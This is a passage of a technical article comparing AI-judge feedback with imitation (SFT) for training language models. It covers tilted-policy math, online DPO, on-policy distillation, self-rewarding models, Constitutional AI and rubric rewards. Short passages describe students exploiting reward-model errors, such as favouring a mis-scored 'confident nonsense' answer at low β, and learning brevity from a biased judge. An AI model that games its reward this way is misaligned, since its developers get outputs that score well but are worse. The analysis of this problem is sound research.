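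To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and limited how much the model could change by adjusting only a handful of parameters.

| Adjustable parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 (26 bytes) | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. An update of 26 bytes cannot hold enough information to teach arithmetic, so the student must have had the ability already, and the rewards only taught it to use that ability more reliably. Morris and colleagues note that similar problems may have appeared in the Qwen models' pre-training data. Some of the gain may also come from format, because their tables list a score of 88% for the same untrained model under another group's set-up. The reward itself came from checking answers against the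 correct number, which is a cleaner signal than any judge's opinion.

Work on reward learning outside language models suggests that the amount of data matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures how far each kind of feedback narrows down the reward function a teacher might have in mind. Demonstrations narrow it most when there are few examples, because each one implies that many alternatives were worse. With unlimited examples, comparisons do better, because they can also rank the alternatives against each other. A student that still makes mediocre attempts could use that ranking, which demonstrations alone don't supply.

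### The judge can only re-weight what the student writes

The first section gave the exact solution to the feedback objective without deriving it. The derivation is short, and it shows where the limit comes from. Written as a sum over answers, the objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ],

in the same notation as before. Write π* for the claimed solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z.

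Solving this for r and substituting it into the sum leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the student. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best student is π* itself. It is called the tilted policy because the reward tilts the old probabilities towards better answers. Because the formula only multiplies the old probabilities, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

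In this example, a student can give three kinds of answer, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. For β = 1, the multipliers are 1, e and e², or about 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Multiplying the starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 by these gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.07, which sum to 1.56. Dividing each result by that sum gives the third row of the table. The last row shows a student that has learned to copy a better teacher exactly.

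| | Vague answer | Sound answer | Excellent answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Student before feedback | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| After feedback, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| After feedback, β = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| After imitating the teacher | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

With β at 0.5, feedback triples the expected reward, but imitation still yields a much higher one. This happens even though the judge makes no mistakes, because the student started out giving so few excellent answers that they remain a minority even after feedback multiplies their odds against vague ones by 55.

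A lower β would fix this if the reward were perfect. Below about 0.28 the student outperforms the teacher, and at 0.1 it gives the excellent answer almost every time. But suppose one answer in a thousand, out of those in the vague column, is confident nonsense. Its true reward is 0, but a reward model trained on almost no such answers scores it 3.

| β | True expected reward, correct scores | True expected reward, one wrong score |
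|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | Almost 0 |

The error hardly matters at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the probability of nonsense by e³⁰, or about ten trillion, before normalisation, so the student produces almost nothing else. Students in real training also exploit errors in the reward, so developers can't make up for a weak starting point just by lowering β.

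The formula also favors feedback by assuming that someone knows the reward of every answer. In practice, the judge sees only a sample. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 2% of pairs, since 1 − 0.99² is about 0.02, and in 47% of batches of 64 answers to the same prompt. A developer would need 459 samples to be 99% sure of seeing it. Most of the pairs in the example would compare two vague answers or a vague one with a sound one, so the judge's verdicts on them could not show that a much better answer exists.

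Fresh rounds of sampling help with this. After one round at β = 0.5, the excellent answer has a probability of 16% and appears in about 30% of pairs. If the developers then repeat the training from this improved student, the multipliers compound, so two rounds at 0.5 have the same effect as one round at 0.25. The judge also scores the student's new answers between rounds, which it can't do if the developers lower β in a single step.

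### A bandit with a hundred answers

Sharma and colleagues used a similar model to explain why SFT might beat AI feedback. Their model is a bandit problem, in which an agent picks one of several actions and receives a reward for it. They ranked 100 actions by true reward. The teacher's choices centred on about the 80th percentile and the student's on about the 40th.

The SFT student learned from 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For the feedback student, the team drew 500,000 pairs from the original student's choices and labelled each pair using the true reward. They fitted a reward function to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula and computed the tilted policy exactly, with β = 0.1. The feedback student improved on the original but still performed much worse than the SFT student.

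The team's setup ruled out most of the usual explanations for feedback doing worse. The labels followed the true reward, there were thousands of pairs for every action, and the team calculated the best policy directly, so no training algorithm could fail. That left poor exploration, since the pairs contained hardly any high-reward actions for feedback to reinforce. The team say feedback might outperform SFT if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile. The feedback student's choices were also less spread out than the SFT student's, which would be an advantage if most of them fell among high-reward actions.

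Both this bandit and the three-answer example leave out generalisation. The hundred actions have nothing in common except their place in the order, whereas two answers about leaves share words and ideas. A reward model trained on comparisons in which sound explanations beat vague ones may therefore correctly score an excellent explanation above both. The bandit also differs from the main experiment it is meant to explain. Every pair in that experiment included an answer from the teacher, so the judge saw some answers well above the student's level. The bandit better describes the standard procedure, in which the student writes both answers.

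### If a reward model adds no information, why train one?

Coverage explains what feedback can't do, but it is harder to explain why feedback through a reward model often works better than training directly on the same verdicts. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that in theory it shouldn't. Offline methods such as DPO use only the original pairs, while online methods also train the student on a reward model's scores for its new answers. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a dataset can't add information about its source. The reward model is learned entirely from the pairs, and the new answers come from the student, so neither adds information about good answers beyond what was in the original verdicts.

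The team also prove that the two methods produce the same student if the reward model and the student can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimisation is exact. Both methods then fit the reward function that makes the observed verdicts most likely. One expresses that function as a score and converts it into a student afterwards, while the other expresses it in terms of the student's log-probabilities from the start. With a KL penalty towards the starting model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best student.

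A related theorem covers training without a judge, where the demonstration always counts as the winner and the student's own latest answer as the loser. If the loss is linear, the student's answers cancel out on average and the update is exactly that of SFT. The no-judge version of *Direct Nash Optimization* beat SFT on GPT-4-Turbo's answers, but it used a loss that the theorem doesn't cover.

Swamy's team then compared the two routes on a real task, summarising Reddit posts, using models from the small open Pythia family. They kept the routes as similar as they could. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the student and learned from the same pairs, with one extra layer to produce a score. Both routes used DPO with the same settings. For the online version, the student wrote 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed the new pair. GPT-4o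 compared the results with reference summaries.

Online training consistently did better, by 10 to 12 points in a test that varied the amount of preference data. Without any new human judgements, it also improved student models already trained with offline DPO on the same pairs.

The team tested several explanations for the gap. A second epoch of offline DPO did not close it, so longer training did not explain the online students' advantage. The online students also scored better on the mathematical objective itself, so they were not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online stage barely helped, though it should have if extra samples made the optimisation easier. The gain also persisted when all the original pairs came from the SFT model's own summaries, so it did not depend on the reward model learning from a wider range of text.

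One clue was that the separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO students did, even on text like their training data. Swamy and colleagues explain this by a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. In their example of a maze, you can check a route by seeing that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the simple test from a limited set of verdicts. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among students that do well on some simple test, while DPO searches among all possible students.

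If this is right, online training should lose its advantage where judging is no simpler than writing. The team tested two such tasks. When the summaries were two words long, online training added at most about one percentage point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training added nothing. A judge would have to know that summary, and could then simply write it out.

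Both results fit the hypothesis, but the two-word result could also arise because there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones. A fixed set of pairs therefore covers them better, and fresh samples add less. The team claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. All the main experiments are on summarisation with small models.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one part of the argument. They agree that a DPO student's implicit reward usually ranks answers less well than a separate reward model, but they prove that the student need not learn to write correct answers in order to rank them. It can rank correct answers ahead by a margin δ without their probability growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ at 0.7 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 1,100, so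 an answer that started at one in a billion could remain rarer than one in 900,000.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with a DPO-style method distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, but it produced no correct routes itself.

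Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker ranking to sensitivity to particular words. They trained models to prefer expressions of agreement over disagreement and then paraphrased the answers. Separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the DPO-style ones ranked only about 2% correctly. If this is the main cause, then the better reward model in Swamy's experiments does better because of how it processes text, and the generation-verification gap explains less than Swamy's team suggest. The Hamiltonian result still shows that a student can learn the judge's distinctions almost perfectly from verdicts alone and be no better at the task.

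### When the judge can see new answers

Much of this changes if the developers can have GPT-4 judge new answers. A fitted reward model contains only the information in the original pairs. GPT-4's verdict on a new answer draws on what GPT-4 learned in its own training, so it can add information that the first batch of verdicts did not contain. The data-processing inequality then implies only that the verdicts can't supply more information than GPT-4 contains.

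New verdicts can also be more informative than old ones. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, the student's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from about 10% to 38%, which raised the maximum average information per verdict from 0.46 bits to 0.96 bits.

With a live judge, it is also important to separate two versions of the generation-verification gap. Swamy's version is about whether the learner can extract a simple scoring rule from verdicts more easily than a way of writing. This can hold even if the judge is no better at judging than at writing. The other version is about whether GPT-4 can recognise better answers than it can write. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad. If so, GPT-4's verdicts would add less to its demonstrations.

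### Scoring every token

Demonstrations also have a coverage problem. In SFT, the student is trained to continue the teacher's text, but once deployed it has to continue its own. If it has a 1% chance at each token of diverging from what the teacher would write, only about 13% of its 200-token answers will contain no divergence. After it diverges, it has to continue text of a kind the demonstrations never covered, and errors can build up.

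On-policy distillation deals with this by having the teacher score the student's own answers, one token at a time. The student writes an answer. The teacher then reads it and reports how likely it would have been to write each token, given the prompt and the student's text so far. In the form that *Muted Distillation* (2026) sets out, token t receives the score

A(t) = log π_T(t) − log π_S(t),

where π_T(t) and π_S(t) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to that token. Suppose the student begins "Leaves turn yellow because the" and continues with "cold", to which it gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.01. The score is log 0.02, or −3.9, and training makes that word less likely at that point. A later token that both models find obvious scores about zero. As *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the division of labour, the student determines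 where supervision falls and the teacher supplies the target probabilities there.

Scoring each token gives a 200-token answer 200 scores, where a judge would give it one. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a small Qwen3 model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. A judge of the whole answer could only have marked it wrong, but a larger model from the same family, scoring each token, heavily penalises the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It hardly penalises the wrong final answer, which follows naturally from what came before.

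On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. In the Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines reproduces, a student that had first imitated a teacher's answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines also trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, while the teacher had taken 70. These figures leave out the work of producing the teacher, and the last comparison favors distillation because reinforcement learning had to find the solution that distillation then copied. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers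 have reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it.

On-policy distillation doesn't completely solve the coverage problem, because the teacher can score only the tokens that the student produces. Thinking Machines therefore starts with ordinary SFT, which can introduce words and patterns the student would never have tried. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends training first on the teacher's own text when on-policy distillation fails. Its experiments suggest that a higher-scoring teacher is not enough, and that the teacher must also have abilities the student has not already seen in training.

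The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Developers can calculate these for any model whose weights they have. If they get only text from a closed model, they still have to choose between its answers and its verdicts.

Even with full access, the student is still trained to match the teacher's behaviour. The scores average zero once it does, so in the three-answer example a perfectly distilled student would stop at the teacher's expected reward of 1.5. Training on correct rewards could raise its expected reward close to 2 if the student sampled the excellent answer often enough for the judge to identify it.

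## When can a judge take a model beyond its demonstrations?

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly, whether through SFT or on-policy distillation, has nothing more to learn from that teacher. A judge can still improve the student if it can tell the student's better answers from its worse ones. This matters most when no better demonstrations are available or when demonstrations have failed to help. Several experiments cover these situations, but only some also tried the obvious alternative of imitating a teacher as strong as the judge.

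### A judge no stronger than the student

If the judge is the same model as the student, imitating the judge's answers is pointless. SFT on a student's own answers changes nothing on average, because

Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the student's parameters. The pushes towards all the different answers cancel out.

Selecting among a student's answers can raise the share of good ones, even if the judge couldn't write a better answer than the student. Suppose half of the student's answers are good, so that half of all random pairs contain one good answer and one bad one. If the judge picks the good answer in 63% of these mixed pairs, then 56.5% of the winners are good (25% from the pairs with two good answers, plus 0.63 times 50%), compared with 43.5% of the losers. The judge is often wrong, but on average it still favors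 good answers.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee and colleagues at Google, tested a judge of about that quality. PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three models they tried as judges, agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The largest, PaLM 2 L, agreed on 78.0%.

In the main experiment, the judge was PaLM 2 L and the student was PaLM 2 XS after SFT on Reddit summaries. The judge explained its view of two summaries, then chose 1 or 2. The team averaged the probability it gave each summary over both orders of presentation to get soft labels such as 0.6 to 0.4. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained the student with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Human evaluators preferred the trained student to the SFT version 71% of the time, and to the original Reddit summaries 79% of the time.

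So the student surpassed its demonstrations, although summaries by Reddit users are not hard to beat. PaLM 2 L wrote none of those demonstrations, so the teacher and judge were mismatched, as they were for Zephyr. Lee's team then repeated the experiment with a judge the same size as the student.

| Comparison | People's preference | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Larger judge with reward model, against SFT | 71% | 59% |
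| Same-size judge with reward model, against SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Same-size judge scoring directly, against SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Same-size judge, direct scoring against reward model | 60% | 56% |

The last column estimates what people would prefer if both summaries were equally long. This correction roughly halves each lead over 50%. The judge that was the same size as the student was nearly as useful as the larger one.

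In direct scoring, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward uses the probability it gives to each grade:

s = Σ i · P(i | x, y), with i running from 1 to 10.

The team then rescaled s to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to grades 6, 7 and 8 for one answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. Both answers would receive a 7 if the judge had to name a single grade, but their scores before rescaling are 7.1 and 6.7. The student can therefore learn from differences too small to change the grade.

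In the same-size summarisation experiment, the judge had been through general instruction tuning and the student through SFT on summaries, so it wasn't quite self-improvement. For helpful dialogue, though, the judge was the same checkpoint the student started from, and people preferred the trained student to that checkpoint 66% of the time. The team still had some outside help, since they used an off-the-shelf model and looked at a dozen examples to pick the final version.

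Lee's team did not test imitation of an equally strong teacher. They could easily have done so for summarisation by having the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS write summaries for the student to copy. For dialogue, the equally strong teacher is the student itself, so the calculation above rules out any gain. A tougher comparison would be imitation of only the answers that the model rates highest, which another group tried.

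### Several rounds of self-judgement

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both student and judge over successive rounds. They first trained Llama 2 70B with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times. An answer could earn up to five points, with the first for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the fifth for expert quality. The team then used DPO to train the model on pairs of its highest- and lowest-graded answers, 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

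| | After SFT | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench, writing, humanities and similar | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

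The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, doubled without any new demonstrations from people or a stronger model. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and this version of the win rate doesn't correct for length. A blind comparison on 50 prompts also showed an improvement, but the human evaluators were the researchers themselves.

Yuan's team also tested imitation. They took 11,254 of the model's answers that it had graded five out of five, added them to the SFT data and tuned how heavily to weight them. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons against the plain SFT model and lost 30%. The model's grades led to improvement when DPO used them to contrast good answers with bad ones, but not when the model only imitated the good ones. In the work on self-judgement, this is the closest to a fair comparison of the two methods, though it is one result with one model.

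The model had some outside help. It generated the grading examples after SFT, but the team kept only those whose order matched human rankings. Training on these examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the first round of self-training added only 1.7 points and the second 1.3. When the team left the examples out, most of the model's grades were four out of five, so few pairs had a clear winner, and the student did much worse. The team also used Llama 2 Chat to write the new prompts and Claude 2 to decide when to stop each stage of training.

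Three models in one sequence can't show where the gains would end. Yuan and colleagues expect them to level off, but the AlpacaEval gain was still about five points in the second round. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes the limit to the judge, whose feedback stops improving if nobody trains it. It describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own evaluations and is trained on those verdicts with DPO to judge better.

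The method helped less in mathematics, code and reasoning, where MT-Bench scores rose by 0.34 points, than in writing and the humanities, where they rose by 0.55. It brought no improvement on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic prompts, and accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell. Yuan's team infer that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) targets the same weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers.

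Whether a model can improve itself this way depends on its generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this gap on GSM8K by letting models filter their own answers and checking whether accuracy rose. The table shows some of its results for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models, as percentages on a relative scale. A negative figure means the filter made the answers worse.

| Model size (parameters) | Multiple-choice verdict | Score after written reasoning |
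|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 14 billion | −6.1 | 1.7 |
| 72 billion | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The smallest model had no gap to exploit. Otherwise, how a model was asked to judge mattered as much as its size. Multiple-choice verdicts would have made the 14-billion-parameter model worse, while scores would have made it slightly better. Yuan's team also found that their SFT model's agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6% when the grading prompt described five levels of quality instead of having the model add up points.

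A self-given reward can also amount to no more than the model's existing habits. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is simply its log-probability under the current student. Putting that reward into the exact solution from the first section gives

π(y) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z,

so likely answers become likelier and rare ones rarer. In the previous section's example, a student gave vague, sound and excellent answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. With β = 1, this reward would raise the share of vague answers to 0.85 and halve the expected true reward from 0.31 to 0.15. It helps only where the student's likeliest answer is also its best. A written verdict is more useful because it can disagree with what the student tends to write. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat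 self-improvement as making a model's behaviour consistent with its own evaluations. That implies a limit too, since a model that has become consistent has nothing left to learn from its evaluations, right or wrong.

### A written rule of conduct

Developers may also want a model to follow a rule for which they have few good demonstrations. Anthropic, for example, wanted an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why. Its earlier assistant, trained with human feedback, often evaded such requests with stock phrases because annotators had rewarded evasion. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

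The method starts with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. The researchers give it a prompt designed to draw out bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. In the paper's example, the model names an app that can do it. They then ask the model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it answers that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it advises against the hacking.

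The team repeated the critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 such prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then used SFT to train a fresh pre-trained model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. So in this first stage, the model learned from the constitution only through demonstrations.

In the second stage, the new model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and another language model judges them. The judge's prompt contains the conversation, one principle and the two replies, labelled A and B. One such principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for A and B become a soft label. The team trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores to train the new model with reinforcement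 learning.

In another version, the judge reasoned before choosing. Its reasoning usually committed it to one option, so the labels came out close to 0 or 1, and students trained on them gave extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better. Too much training produced replies that were overly harsh or ended in boilerplate reassurance.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the models found the final student clearly more harmless than the student that had only imitated revisions, and also more harmless than Anthropic's earlier model, which had learned helpfulness and harmlessness from human feedback. The second comparison was not quite even, because the team had told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones, and the human labels behind the earlier model predated that instruction. The mismatch does show a practical advantage of written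 principles. When the developers changed their minds about evasion, they could rewrite a sentence and run the judge again, whereas collecting new human labels would have taken months of work or at least a lot of money.

The comparison with imitation is closer to a fair test than Lee's, because models of similar strength wrote the revisions and gave the verdicts. But the reinforcement-learning stage also used about 965,000 extra prompts. Nobody trained a student to imitate revised replies to those prompts too, so some of the stage's gain may come from the extra prompts. The principles don't favour either method, since the team used them to guide both.

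There is some reason to think the judge's verdicts added to what the student learned from demonstrations. Bai and colleagues report that the first revision removed most of the harm and that later ones made less obvious improvements, so more rounds of revision may not have produced much better demonstrations. They also describe the two stages as complementary, because imitating revisions moves the student towards replies worth rewarding and so reduces the exploration needed during reinforcement learning. In the previous section's terms, the demonstrations provide coverage and the judge then re-weights it.

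Lee's team found a similar advantage for harmlessness with a judge much larger than the student. People rated 88% of replies as harmless for the student trained on PaLM 2 L's verdicts, compared with 76% for the one trained on human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Correcting for length widened the lead slightly. This comparison also lacked a student trained to imitate PaLM 2 L's own replies to the same prompts, so it is unclear whether the judge's verdicts were necessary or whether training on a few thousand of its replies would have been enough.

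### Judging the answers as the student improves

Fixed pairs go out of date as a student learns. Suppose the first pairs on the leaf question compare the pigment explanation with the claim that cold dries the leaves out. After some training, the student nearly always talks about pigments, but it may start to add that the leaf makes new yellow pigment in autumn. None of the old pairs contains that mistake, so a reward model fitted to them may miss it, whereas the next batch sent to a live judge will include it.

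Guo and colleagues proposed online AI feedback in 2024 to deal with this. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), each training step samples two answers from the current student, a language model picks the better one, and the student learns from the pair at once. The loss can be the same DPO loss as in the first section, with only the source of the pairs changed. People couldn't label pairs that quickly for a reasonable price.

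Lee's experiment compared a live judge with stored verdicts, using the same PaLM 2 XS model as judge in both versions. In one, its verdicts on a fixed set of pairs trained a reward model, and in the other it scored every answer during training. People preferred the student trained with the live judge 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Lee's team suggest that the reward model copies the judge imperfectly and becomes less reliable as the student's answers move away from those it was trained on. The live judge also gave scores instead of choices, which may account for part of the difference.

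*Direct Nash Optimization* supports the same conclusion with a stronger judge. Training on fresh answers and verdicts beat training on UltraFeedback's fixed pairs by about three points after the length correction. The fixed pairs consisted of other models' answers, so this comparison changes both when the answers were written and which model wrote them. Imitating an equally strong teacher did worse than either method in the same experiment.

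Live judging also seems to work beyond text-only models. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) applied online DPO to models that answer questions about images. A 7-billion-parameter judge could improve the student's overall results, though a 34-billion-parameter judge gave more consistent gains across benchmarks.

Online feedback has its own inefficiencies. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that a choice between two answers conveys much less information than the judge could give, and that loss functions designed for fixed data don't suit continual updates. It proposes using the judge's numerical reward directly. Online judging can also hold up each training step. Judging in rounds, as Yuan's team did, is a compromise that avoids this delay but lets the student's answers drift a little within each round.

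### Giving the judge a rubric

A judge may also have information that the student's demonstrations lacked, such as a correct answer, a program that tests the output, or a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt). Rubrics have become a common way to extend reinforcement learning to questions with no single checkable answer, such as requests for medical advice.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) shows how a language model can write rubrics. The model receives a question with a reference answer and produces a list of criteria, each with a title, a description and a weight. The criteria fall into four categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid. Important criteria cover reasoning or completeness, optional criteria cover style or extra depth, and pitfall criteria name common mistakes or omissions.

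To turn the judge's findings into a reward, the simplest formula is a weighted average,

r(y) = Σ w(j) · c(j, y) / Σ w(j),

where w(j) is the weight of criterion j, and c(j, y) is 1 if answer y satisfies it and 0 if not. The table applies this to the leaf question, with invented criteria and weights. Answer A gives the full pigment explanation at some length. Answer B briefly claims that the cold dries the leaves out. Answer C briefly explains that the green pigment breaks down, but adds that the leaf then makes new yellow pigment.

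| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: explains that the green pigment breaks down | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Important: explains that the yellow pigment was there already | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall: does not blame the cold for drying the leaves | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Optional: stays under 60 words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

If GRPO trained the student on these three answers, it would compare each reward with their average of 0.58. A is 0.33 above the average, C is 0.17 above, and B is 0.50 below. Training would make C somewhat more likely despite its error, because the other two rewards average less than C's. If most answers in the batch were as good as A, C would be below average and training would make it less likely.

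The rubric makes judging easier. Without one, judging requires knowing why leaves turn yellow, noticing C's mistake and deciding how much it matters. With the rubric, the judge only has to check whether particular statements appear in the answer. The knowledge and priorities must then come from elsewhere, in this case from the reference answer and the model that wrote the criteria.

A reference answer is also a demonstration that a developer could train the student to imitate, so SFT on the reference answers is the natural baseline for a rubric derived from them. SFT teaches every token of the reference, while the rubric keeps only a few requirements that many different answers could satisfy. Rubrics may therefore do well just because they are a better way to pass on the reference answer, rather than because of any ability of the judge.

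The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* allow the rubric to go somewhat further than the reference answer it is based on. They describe that answer as "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive" and say to use it only as guidance, so the model that writes the rubric can add its own criteria. The reward then combines information from whoever wrote the reference, information from the model that wrote the rubric, and the judge's reading of the student's answer.

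When a rubric is written without a reference answer, its information comes only from its writer, so the alternative is to train the student to imitate the writer's own answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared the two methods, and checklists worked clearly better than imitation when the student had already been through post-training. A single overall score from the same judge brought no improvement, so the gain must have come from spelling out the criteria or from the short programs that checked some of them. The two methods performed more similarly for a student fresh from pre-training, which still had much to gain from imitation.

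Other designs bring in information from outside both models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes QuRL, which takes its criteria for each question from web sources and uses them as rewards in GRPO. Another method in the survey writes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical proofs and calculations, which a check of the final number would miss. The survey also cites work in which combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with exact checks for closed ones did better than using either alone. Tools that count words or run code can also provide information that the judge may be unable to work out reliably by reading, and no demonstration would show whether the student's own new answer passes such checks.

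### A fault of style

Some faults are easier to point out than to correct with demonstrations. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, studied the formulaic style of Chinese text from language models. Phrases of the form "not only … but even more" appeared 3.24 times per thousand words in the models' output and 0.12 times in human exam essays. One popular theory is that the style comes from training on text alone, since people hear an inner voice as they write and models don't. If so, training on something closer to speech should make the style less formulaic.

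Qian tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is tiny by current standards. Further pre-training on text interleaved with phonetic spellings made the output more repetitive but no more like speech. A second attempt gave the model plans for pauses and sentence rhythm, which it mostly didn't follow. A third rewarded text that sounded like human speech when a program read it aloud. This improved the automatic measurements, but people preferred the supposedly better text in only 8 of 16 pairs, and a language-model judge preferred it in 9.

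Training on the judge's verdicts worked better. The small student model wrote eight short essays for each prompt, and a judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared pairs of them in both orders. Qian kept the pairs where the two verdicts agreed and trained the student with DPO on 89 of them, which took four and a half minutes. On 24 new pairs from 8 prompts, the judge preferred the trained student's essay 18 times and the original's twice, with 4 ties. Counting ties as half, the trained student's win rate was 83%, with a confidence interval from 71% to 94%. It also stopped falling into repetition loops.

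The experiment was small, and the same judge supplied the training verdicts and the final evaluation. Qian did not establish that people share the judge's preferences. The repetition figure is firmer evidence because a program measured it. The comparison with the speech experiments is weaker evidence about verdicts than it might seem, because the judge's choices were directly about what makes an essay sound mechanical, and the phonetic spellings and rhythm plans carried little or no information about that.

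Training on more verdicts initially made the student worse. When Qian used 240 pairs, the essays shrank to a median of 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. The judge had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs, and the student had learned brevity along with style. Qian then added a small SFT term to the loss, which rewards the student for keeping the winning essays likely. Too much weight on this term removed the improvement in style, but a weight of 0.1 preserved it and restored some of the length. The paper reports the new length as 213 characters in one place and a median of 156 in another, both well short of 300. The judge preferred this version to the original 77% of the time, no more often than it preferred the student trained on 89 pairs.

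Qian never had the student imitate a strong writer. The 86 human exam essays were used only for comparison, and GLM-5.3-Flash wrote no essays for the student to copy. SFT on the human essays, or on essays written by GLM-5.3-Flash, might also have removed the stock phrases, but its training data could not have included the student's own repetition loops, marked as bad.

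## Does the judge have to be strong?

A preference pair gives the student a contrast between two answers and a verdict on which is better. The verdict can take very little effort to produce. In 2025, one team used no judge and assumed that the larger of two small models had written the better answer. Its student was as good as one trained on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. But later experiments found that the student learns any consistent difference between the winning and losing answers, including ones the developers never wanted.

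### Learning from two weak answers

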